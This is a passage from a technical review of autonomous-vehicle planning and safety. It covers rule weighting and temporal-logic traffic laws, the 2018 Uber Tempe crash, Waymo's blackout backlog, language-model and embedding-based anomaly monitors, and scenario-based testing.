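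Weights do not guarantee that the planner will follow the ranking of the rules. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000, comfort has a weight of 1, and each violation is squared before it is weighted. A safety violation of 0.1 then adds a penalty of 10, and a comfort violation of 4 adds 16, so the planner accepts the small safety violation for a smoother ride. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their weights as a bias towards the right priorities.

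In return, the planner typically needed only 28 milliseconds per plan. In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the human drivers', though on three of the rules it was two to three points worse. In every cycle, it also recorded by how much it broke each rule. A similar log from the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes could show whether they detected the closure but gave it too little weight.

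Someone still has to choose the ranking, and *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a way to fit it to people's judgements in different driving contexts. A program starts with one ranking, swaps the priority of two groups of rules, and keeps the swap if the new ranking agrees with more of the human judgements. It stops when no swap helps. The result depends on which scenes people judged, so a set of scenes with few lane closures would provide little evidence about how to rank the rules at a lane closure.

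### Traffic law in temporal logic

Traffic laws often specify what must happen before, after or while something else is true. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "once" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a computer can check whether a recorded or planned drive obeys such a law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits each rule into a premise about the surroundings and a conclusion about what the driver must do, and puts any exceptions in the premise.

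For a stop sign, the premise could be that the sign applies and no officer is directing traffic, and the conclusion that the car stops before the line. The Texas school-bus law needs "until", because a stopped car must wait for one of three permitted events, such as the bus's signal turning off. On East Oltorf Street, this rule would have failed if the software had accepted the remote assistant's "No" as proof that the signal was off.

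Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, published in 2020, wrote rules for German interstates using national law, an international convention and court decisions. In words, their rule on stopping is:

Whenever the car is not in congestion and no vehicle is standing ahead of it in its lane, the car is not at a standstill.

They define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane, each moving at no more than 2.78 metres per second (about 6 mph). A car that stopped on an open freeway for a stop sign on a passing truck would violate the rule, whatever had gone wrong in its software. The first car to stop for a fallen tree or a flooded lane would also violate it, because only other vehicles count as a reason to stop.

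Their rule on unnecessary braking has the same gap. With no vehicle ahead in the lane, any braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. If a vehicle is ahead at a safe distance, the car may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle. The braking described in most of the typical Tesla complaints would violate this rule. Losing 20 mph in one second means braking at 8.9 m/s², although the rule would allow losing 10 mph over three seconds, which is 1.5 m/s².

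The researchers' description in words allows for "an obstacle in front", but the formula counts only vehicles, so an emergency stop for a child on an otherwise empty road would count as unnecessary. The formula also uses "if the car is braking, then" where it seems to need "the car is braking and". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so every car that was not braking would count as braking unnecessarily. The published results show that the software did not work this way, but the example shows how easily a precise rule can differ from what its writers meant.

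Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German highways. Every vehicle complied with the stopping rule, but none stopped, so the data did not test the rule on justified stops. About 5% broke the rule against unnecessary braking. Some of those drivers may have braked for no reason, and others may have had a reason that the formula left out.

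Only 63% of the drivers always kept a safe distance, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance rule was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very hard braking, so two cars at 65 mph needed a gap of only about 11 metres. A system that copied these drivers would often break the law, while a car that kept the 37 metres from the RSS example would leave gaps that other drivers might move into.

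*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the method to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Such rules can specify exactly when a stop sign applies, but the car still has to link each sign to a lane before it can use the rules.

### Adding rules to learned planners

Developers can combine written rules with a learned planner instead of replacing it, for example by filtering the planner's output. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) leaves the planner VAD unchanged and treats its path as a suggestion. The added software computes several alternatives and discards any that would bring the car too close to the predicted position of another road user. The car takes the best remaining path, or follows the centre line of its route if there is none.

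On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, this raised VAD's driving score from 42.26 to 55.89. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the cars completed more of their routes, so collisions per distance driven fell by about a third. The filter checks clearance rather than traffic law, so it would accept a path past a school bus with its stop arm out as long as nothing was in the way. A filter that only rejected dangerous paths would also accept most needless stops, because a stationary car usually stays clear of whatever is ahead.

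Another way is to reward the model during training for following rules. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a small vision-language-action model to imitate an expert in the CARLA simulator. They then had it propose several slightly different actions for each scene. A program estimated where each action would take the car and checked it against three rules on speed, following distance and giving way, all based on the UK's Highway Code.

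An action scored +1 for each rule it satisfied and −1 for each rule it broke. A rule that did not apply to the scene had no effect. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for rules satisfied, minus a penalty for differing from the expert's action. Training then made the actions with above-average rewards more likely. The share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, so failures fell by about two thirds.

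That figure depends on how the program gets its information about which rules apply. A separate vision-language model labels each image with facts such as whether a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing. Dagda and colleagues used these labels in both training and testing. If the model missed a pedestrian, both the reward and the test would count driving on as correct. The tests were also open-loop.

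Rules can also score or adjust a learned planner's proposals. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists published results from nuPlan, a closed-loop test. In a set of difficult scenes where other vehicles react to the car, a learned model called Diffusion Planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 with rule-based refinement. The combination also beat PDM-Closed, a planner that uses rules to generate and score its own paths, which scored 75.2.

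| How the rules were used | Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering VAD's paths | Driving score, closed loop | 42.26 | 55.89 |
| Rewarding compliance in training | Rule checks passed, open loop | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Refining Diffusion Planner's paths | nuPlan score, closed loop | 69.2 | 82.0 |

*FlowDrive* (2025) reports a wider gap on interPlan, where all the planners score much lower. PDM-Closed scored 41.23 and Diffusion Planner 24.71. But PDM-Closed has an advantage because it scores its paths with a function much like the benchmark's own. In nuPlan, the planners also receive the exact position of every object and a detailed map, so the results do not show how well rules work when perception is wrong.

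Rule-based planners can also supply training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model on decisions that three such planners made in simulation. For each type of scene, the training examples come from the planner that drove best. The explanations in these examples accurately describe what the planner did, but the trained model's explanations may still not describe its own decisions accurately, a problem that Chembu and colleagues found in existing models.

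### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 120 metres from the nearest intersection. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

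| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
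| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

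The investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds that the software could still have predicted a crossing from a person's measured movement if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Both the failure to consider jaywalking and the discarded positions therefore contributed to the wrong prediction.

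Another rule made the software wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

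The delay probably mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted later. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before the impact.

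The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company had evidence that its design left out a common situation.

This supports the argument that people cannot list every relevant situation in advance. It also shows an advantage of written rules, because investigators could identify the faulty assumptions and Uber could change them. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. When Uber ran it on the sensor data from the crash, it classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before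 the original time of impact. But Uber made these changes after studying that crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

The same omission can easily happen again. The giving-way rule that Dagda and colleagues used in 2026 covers pedestrians at junctions and at marked or light-controlled crossings, so it would not apply to a woman crossing in the middle of a block, as in Tempe.

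### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, with vehicles leaving in order of arrival. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The written rule was adequate, but the procedure for confirming it was overwhelmed.

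The cars sometimes also sent requests for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

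A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 assistants each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. On a normal day they receive only 20 a minute. Now suppose 300 cars each drive for a minute between dark signals and ask for confirmation at every one. The assistants can answer each car only once every 3.3 minutes, so each car spends about 2.3 of those minutes waiting at a junction. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how long they waited.

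The requests had a common cause, so a procedure that worked for one broken signal failed when hundreds broke at once. Fortune (2025), which interviewed Koopman, notes that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. A single stopped car is usually a minor nuisance, but many can block junctions for everyone else.

Waymo addressed the problem by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the need for confirmations, for the same reason that advance notice of lane closures helps in construction zones. The cars would still need an exception for the police officers who directed traffic at some of the junctions.

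Waymo at first said only that the scale of the power cut had kept some cars stationary longer than usual. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called on the company to be much more forthcoming about the traffic jams and other recent incidents. Waymo later explained the backlog, but 7,000 successful crossings are hard to interpret without the number of unsuccessful ones.

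### Whether judgement can be written down or verified

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that good driving depends on judgement that nobody can list as rules. Waymo, whose design is only partly end-to-end, argued similarly for data over "brittle human priors". Attempts to write the rules have produced some of the best evidence for this view.

The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a project in which researchers, a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm formalised 111 German traffic rules for highways. Because the law contains vague terms, they had to write each rule twice, once to identify behaviour that definitely complies and once to identify behaviour that definitely does not. Anything in between still requires judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also accept that the meaning of "being careful" is open to interpretation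 and depends on changing social norms.

A planner with many rules also has to work out which ones apply. *REINS* (2026) describes a planner that has a database of 1,023 driving rules and applies only the two or three relevant to the scene at each step. This selection still depends on getting the context right, because if it misses a lane closure, even a well-written rule about lane closures has no effect.

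Defenders of rules reply that nobody can verify learned judgement by test driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving at 30 mph. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software, because the change could introduce a new fault.

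Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which is less than 1% of that distance. Even if none of those miles had included a fatal accident, they would show only that the fatal accident rate was probably below about half the human rate. That would be valuable, but far from a thousandfold improvement. However, the researchers chose the target themselves, and a less demanding one would need much less driving. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the safety standard, which it designed.

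Driving tests do not clearly favour either side. Look replaced the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model, with each of 16 hand-written planners that used UniAD's imperfect perception. In a realistic closed-loop simulator, nine of them did better than the original and seven did worse. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner had hit a car, so UniAD's perception was good enough to avoid a crash in those 31 runs.

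But WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The hand-written planners that Look tested also work mainly with distances and predicted movements, so their success is weak evidence about whether written traffic laws improve driving. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests scenes in which several traffic rules apply together. UniAD's driving score was 27.59 on these scenes, compared with 45.81 on Bench2Drive. This suggests that learned planners struggle with combinations of rules, although the new scenes also have more complex traffic.

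The two sides disagree less about the stop sign. A developer could prove that a planner always stops for an applicable sign, but the proof would assume that the software has correctly identified which signs apply. In most current systems, that information comes at least partly from a trained network.

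## Monitors that check whether an action fits the scene

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks a driving system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It might catch the error when a trained network misjudges whether a sign applies. But "wrong" is hard to define for a stop sign on a billboard, because the sign looks exactly as a stop sign should.

### Why monitors for unknown objects miss a billboard

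Older monitors look for unfamiliar input. Some estimate how uncertain the object detector is, and others measure how much the camera image differs from images of ordinary driving. Either might react to an elephant on the road. But in a semantic anomaly, every object is familiar and only the arrangement is strange. The detector may correctly identify both a stop sign and a billboard with high confidence.

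Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of monitor in the CARLA simulator. Their scenes included stop signs on billboards and posters, trucks carrying traffic lights, and out-of-place objects such as a boat or an elephant. They set each monitor to raise an alarm in 5% of observations on ordinary drives. The monitor that estimated the detector's uncertainty caught 13% of the pictured stop signs, and the one that measured visual difference caught 31%. The second monitor caught 67% of the out-of-place objects because they looked different.

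### Asking a language model about the scene

Elhafsi and colleagues proposed using a language model instead. Twice a second, an object detector converted the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard". The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then worked through four questions about each object:

- Is it common to see this while driving?
- Can it influence the car's behaviour?
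- Can the car drive safely near it?
- Could it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?

Finally, the model classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous. It caught 92% of the 50 anomalies, compared with 30% and 48% for the older monitors. It also raised false alarms in 22% of ordinary observations, and in 46% of those from drives past traffic lights.

The scoring was generous because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view. If a billboard is in view for five seconds, the monitor checks it ten times, and raising an alarm at random on 22% of checks would catch it about 92% of the time. But across all the scenes, the visual-difference monitor had nearly the same false-alarm rate, 21%, and caught only 48% of anomalies under the same scoring, so the language model's result was probably not just luck.

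Many of the language model's mistakes began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a nonexistent billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the model caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The model also made its own errors, such as classifying a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Listing the same objects in a different order reversed that answer.

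The language model also could not replace the older monitors. It caught 9% of the object detector's errors, while the uncertainty monitor caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate.

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, prepared a similar test from 12 real failures, including a truck with printed stop signs and flags that a car's software had classified as traffic lights. The phrases they gave the object detector to search for included descriptions of the anomalies themselves, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". An engineer can write such a phrase only after someone has thought of the problem, so the test does not measure how well the method would handle an unforeseen one.

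### Comparing a scene with ordinary ones

A faster method is to compare each scene with a store of ordinary ones. A neural network converts an image or a description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, scored a new scene's embedding *e* against the stored embeddings *eᵢ*. Their simplest score was

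score = −max over *i* of (*eᵢ* · *e*) / (|*eᵢ*| |*e*|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold that 95% of the ordinary scenes stay below. For example, if the threshold is −0.90, a scene whose best match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes. A scene whose best match has a similarity of 0.85 scores −0.85 and triggers an alarm.

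In CARLA, a version that used correct text descriptions caught 95% of anomalies and a version that used camera images directly caught 86%, both with a 5% false-alarm rate. But the stored images included the same routes without the anomalies. When the researchers removed those routes, the image version's false-alarm rate rose to 57% because it reacted to unfamiliar streets.

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, had the same problem when they compared parts of images. In one scene, their method flagged an unusual-looking truck but not the traffic lights on it. They also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the images. It caught 12% of the frames with a stop sign on a billboard and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. The best embedding method caught 17%, with false alarms in 11% of the others.

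GPT-4o raised fewer alarms than the embedding method, but its alarms were more informative. It was four times as likely to raise an alarm in a frame with a misleading sign as in a frame without one, while the embedding method was only about 1.5 times as likely. Ronecker and colleagues suggest that their prompt gave GPT-4o too few examples of what counts as an anomaly. They also scored every frame separately, which is much stricter than requiring one alarm per billboard.

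### Asking about one layer at a time

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, used real driving images and more structured questions. Their method, SAVANT, has a vision-language model describe four layers of the scene in turn: the street, the signs and other infrastructure, the movable objects, and the weather and light. In a fifth query, the model checks the image and all four descriptions for inconsistencies.

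Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 62% of the anomalies when asked a single yes-or-no question and 90% when asked the five queries. Its overall accuracy rose from 73% to 88% after the researchers also optimised the prompts. With the yes-or-no question alone, accuracy was 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for GPT-5, 78% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude Opus 4.1. The companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

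The researchers also used SAVANT to label thousands of images, corrected many of the labels by hand, and trained a small open model on them. With a single query, that model reached 93.8% accuracy and caught 90.8% of the anomalies. It answered in 0.08 seconds, while the five queries to Gemini took 17.8 seconds. Its training and test images came from the same collection, so it may do less well on new kinds of anomaly.

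Half of the test images were anomalous, which made the alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. If one road image in 10,000 were anomalous, the model would raise about 350 false alarms for each real anomaly it caught, so a car that braked at every alarm would be far worse than one that occasionally stopped for a billboard.

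### Comparing what the car did with what the scene required

In 2026, Adejumo and colleagues built a monitor that judges whether the car's action fits the scene, because a strange scene is not always a problem. The Tesla that stopped for a billboard needed correcting only because it stopped. If it had driven past, an alarm about the scene would have been useless.

Their collection of 112 scenarios follows the same idea. Each entry names an object, its usual setting and the misleading setting, and gives a right action, a wrong action and a one-sentence example, so the same scene can produce both a normal clip and an anomalous one. The scenarios fall into ten categories, including objects that resemble traffic signs, reflections and screens, unusual cargo, and emergency scenes.

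The monitor works in two stages:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, receives up to 2.5 seconds of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip. The cut is meant to hide the outcome. The model answers whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. The model then receives a short description of how the car actually moved and compares it with the first answer under a fixed rule.

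| What the scene requires | Motion that counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

In one clip, a stop sign is painted on a billboard above a free-flowing highway. In the first stage, the model answered that a real stop sign would never hang there and that the car should continue. According to the motion description, the car had slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. The monitor raised an alarm because this did not match the model's answer.

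The table also shows that the monitor counts "slowed" as a match for "continue", so it would miss a car that lost 20 mph for a billboard without stopping. Most of the Tesla complaints described slowdowns of that kind. The rule's fifth type of motion, "moved off", matches none of the requirements. That makes sense beside a loading school bus, but not at an ordinary stop sign once the junction is clear.

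### Needless stops and missed hazards

Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips from 15 scenario families. They compared it with a simpler monitor in which the same model processed the video and produced a verdict in one step.

| | One-step monitor | Two-stage monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Wrong actions caught, of 110 | 59 | 85 |
| False alarms, of 125 correct actions | 9 | 15 |

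The second stage added almost no errors. The final verdict was right in 180 of the 181 clips where the first answer was acceptable. The hard part is still working out what the scene requires, which is the same problem the driving system has.

In a variant, the researchers marked the moment of decision in each clip by hand. The monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose. Missed hazards are often the more dangerous kind of error. One possible reason for the gap is that the prompt told the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which helps with a billboard but does not explain why a car must stop for a hose.

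The 83.0% may be too high, because the researchers chose the wording of the instruction about pictures by testing more than 30 versions on the same 235 clips. Results varied widely between scenario families. Half of the variant's 42 errors came from one family, which shows a road mural, and the one-step monitor did better on that family.

Further training can teach a monitor to recognise particular anomalies without making it better at judging unfamiliar ones. When the training and test clips came from the same scenario families, a further-trained version reached 93.6% accuracy. When the researchers kept whole families out of the training data, the best further-trained version reached 73.6%, below the 82.1% of the variant without further training.

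### How far a car travels before the alarm

The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds to reach a verdict, and more than 110 seconds in a tenth of clips. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in the median time. Long before the alarm, the car would have stopped for the billboard, and the car behind might have hit it. In its tested form, the monitor also judges an action only after the car has taken it, so it could not have prevented the stop however quickly it ran.

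It could still be useful for reviewing recordings. A company could run it overnight on a fleet's video to find needless stops, then use those scenes for training. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time rather than cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

Other designs are much faster, although the teams measured them on different computers.

| Monitor | Time per answer | Distance travelled at 65 mph |
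|---|---|---|
| Small text-embedding model with object detector (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| SAVANT's small trained model | 0.08 s | 2.3 m |
| Compact vision-language model (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| SAVANT with five queries | 17.8 s | 516 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 18.9 s | 548 m |
| Action-conditioned monitor, variant | 46.9 s | 1,360 m |

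Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose the half-second monitor in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*. It is a model with 7 billion parameters that would run alongside the driving software. They have tested it only on public datasets, including video from a hazard-perception test for learner drivers. On that video, it caught 77% of the hazards but flagged 84 of 180 normal examples, or 47%. A more compressed version was slightly faster but caught only 11% of the hazards.

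Runwal and colleagues wanted a monitor that would catch at least 90% of hazards and respond within a second, with at least 80% of its alarms being real. They report meeting the 80% target, but on still photographs, most of which showed damaged roads. In the video test, only 38% of the alarms were real.

They suggest waiting for several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If the checks were independent, requiring three alarms would reduce false alarms from 47% to about 10%, but also the share of hazards caught from 77% to 46%. The checks are not really independent, because a model that misreads a building in one frame will probably misread it in the next. Waiting for repeated alarms would therefore remove fewer false alarms than calculated, and it would also delay the car's reaction.

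### Slowing down while a slower model works

A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), warns that time spent on diagnosis can cause the collision that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

 

Sinha and colleagues address this by combining a fast check with a slow one. The embedding comparison runs continuously. When it raises an alarm, a language model starts assessing whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use, such as landing a drone at a different site. Meanwhile, the vehicle follows a path that keeps every available fallback within reach, usually by slowing down. A car, for example, might stay able to either drive on or pull onto the shoulder until the model finishes.

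The researchers tested the planning method in 500 simulated drone scenarios. With this method, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started looking for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The test did not measure whether the model chose the right fallback.

The guarantee also depends on the answer arriving in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 with written reasoning averaged 18.9 seconds in the team's later timing tests. To keep every option available for that long on a freeway, the car would have to slow down a lot, and each false alarm from the fast check would slow it again.

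### Checking a plan before the car carries it out

A monitor can gain time by checking the planned path instead of the completed movement. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) did this with Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes a reason for its decision and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Their monitor uses a second model to check whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre.

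The researchers judged 150 of the written reasons by hand and found a third unreliable, mostly because the reasons described something the images did not support. The path did not match 26 of the 100 reliable reasons. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

The best version of the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. An earlier version raised a false alarm in a scene where the driving model's stated plan was to move slightly left around a bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The researchers fixed the error by giving the monitor the path's position relative to the lane.

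This method cannot catch a plan that matches a wrong reason. If the driving model's output gives the sign ahead as the reason it must stop, but the sign is on a billboard, a plan to stop still matches that reason. The action-conditioned monitor could catch that error because it interprets the scene separately, but it would need to work on planned paths and run much faster.

### What to do after an alarm

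A car that cannot continue safely normally aims for a minimal risk condition, a state in which the remaining danger is as low as the car can reasonably make it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists the usual steps as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. These steps are based on the assumption that less movement means less risk.

That assumption often fails on a freeway. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a lane is usually not considered safe, while the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. A car that does stop in a lane should give high priority to rejoining traffic or reaching the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car must assess its surroundings before choosing a manoeuvre that minimises risk, so the fallback also needs context.

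In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) want a monitor to hand over to a human or a more capable reasoning system before the car acts. That may work at low speed, but a person needs time to answer and can be wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin was.

The right response depends on the type of error. A car that is braking for a billboard should release the brakes, while a car about to drive over a fire hose should apply them. A monitor that only reports a strange scene gives the same alarm in both cases, so a car that stopped at every alarm would still stop needlessly for the billboard. The first stage of the action-conditioned monitor provides the missing information because it outputs the action that the scene requires.

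Letting a monitor cancel braking is risky, however, because an object it classifies as a picture might be a real child. A safer design might let the monitor soften the braking while the object is still far away, but not cancel it. Braking gently at 2 m/s², a car takes 14.5 seconds to stop from 65 mph. A monitor that takes half a second per check could check the scene about 29 times before the car stopped, while one that takes 46.9 seconds would not finish its first check.

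## Testing on rare and unfamiliar situations

Before a company puts a planner or a monitor on the road, it needs to know how the software handles rare scenes. It can drive until such scenes turn up, which takes a very long time but can reveal scenes that nobody thought of. It can also describe scenes in advance and stage them, which is much faster but covers only what someone has imagined.

### How far a fleet must drive to meet a rare situation

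Suppose a situation such as a truck carrying a stop sign along a freeway arises on average once per million miles. If encounters are independent and equally likely on every mile, the probability of at least one in *m* million miles is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. A fleet that drives one million miles has a 63% chance of encountering the situation. For a 95% chance, it must drive about three million miles (*m* = ln 20 ≈ 3).

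Testers learn little from a single encounter about how well the car copes. If the fleet meets a particular kind of truck once per million miles and the software mishandles one in ten, failures occur once per 10 million miles on average, and the fleet needs to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Both figures are probably too low, because encounters tend to cluster. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in spring 2026, and 12 of those times fell on two days. At the same average rate, clustering leaves longer gaps between encounters, so a fleet must drive further to be 95% sure of having one. The test miles must also resemble the miles the cars will drive later, because a fleet that stays off freeways will never encounter the truck.

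The bigger difficulty is the number of rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 million miles. Together they arise once per 100,000 miles, so a fleet has about 100 encounters in 10 million miles. A few are repeats, so the expected number of different kinds is 1,000 × (1 − e⁻⁰·¹), or about 95. Fixing all 95 reduces the total rate by only 9.5%, which raises the average distance between unsolved situations from 100,000 miles to about 110,500.

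Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA, so that work would take five weeks of driving at that rate. The next 10 million miles would reveal about 86 new kinds, and finding half of the original 1,000 would take 69 million miles.

This calculation assumes that the company notices every encounter and that each fix works without breaking anything else. Waymo's updates for school buses and construction zones show that fixes often fall short. The calculation also assumes that all the kinds are equally common, which is unrealistic and makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose five kinds, each arising once per million miles, cause half of the encounters, and 500 kinds at the original rate cause the other half. In 10 million miles, the fleet would almost certainly meet all five common kinds, along with about 48 of the rare ones. Fixing them would remove about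 55% of all encounters. Progress would then slow sharply, because fixing the kinds met in the next 10 million miles would remove less than a tenth of the remaining encounters.

Fatal accidents are rarer still. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles, gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety limit, though manufacturers may propose a different measure. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At 30 mph that is 900 million miles, more than four times the distance Waymo reported in 2026. Manufacturers need approval before they have a fleet that could drive that far, so the European Union bases much of its assessment on written traffic scenarios.

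### From a description to a single test

Engineers usually specify a scenario in three steps. They start with a description in words, called a functional scenario. They then replace the words with ranges of numbers, which gives a logical scenario. Finally, they choose one number from each range to get a concrete scenario, which they can run in a simulator or on a test track.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
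| Functional | On a freeway, the car follows a truck that carries a stop sign facing backwards. The car should keep driving. |
| Logical | Speed 25 to 31 m/s; distance to the truck 30 to 100 m; height of the sign 1 to 3 m; angle of the sign 0° to 60°; height of the sun 0° to 60° |
| Concrete | Speed 29 m/s; distance 50 m; height of the sign 1.5 m; angle 10°; height of the sun 20° |

With ten values for each of the five quantities, this one sentence produces 100,000 concrete tests. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 830 hours of driving, which is feasible in simulation on many computers at once but not on a test track.

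Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to test, and several international standards address how to do so. ISO 34502 sets out a general framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. According to ISO's *Road vehicles*, the newer ISO 34505, published in 2025, gives criteria for rating a scenario by how often it occurs, how critical it is and how complex it is. Each test case also needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a place to run it (such as a simulator or a track) and an expected result.

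The stop sign on the truck could easily rank low on all three criteria. It is rare, and it involves only one other vehicle. Testers often measure how critical a scene is by how close the road users come to colliding, but here nobody is on a collision course until the car brakes in response to the sign. Writing down the expected result helps more, because the tester has to decide in advance that the car should not react to the sign.

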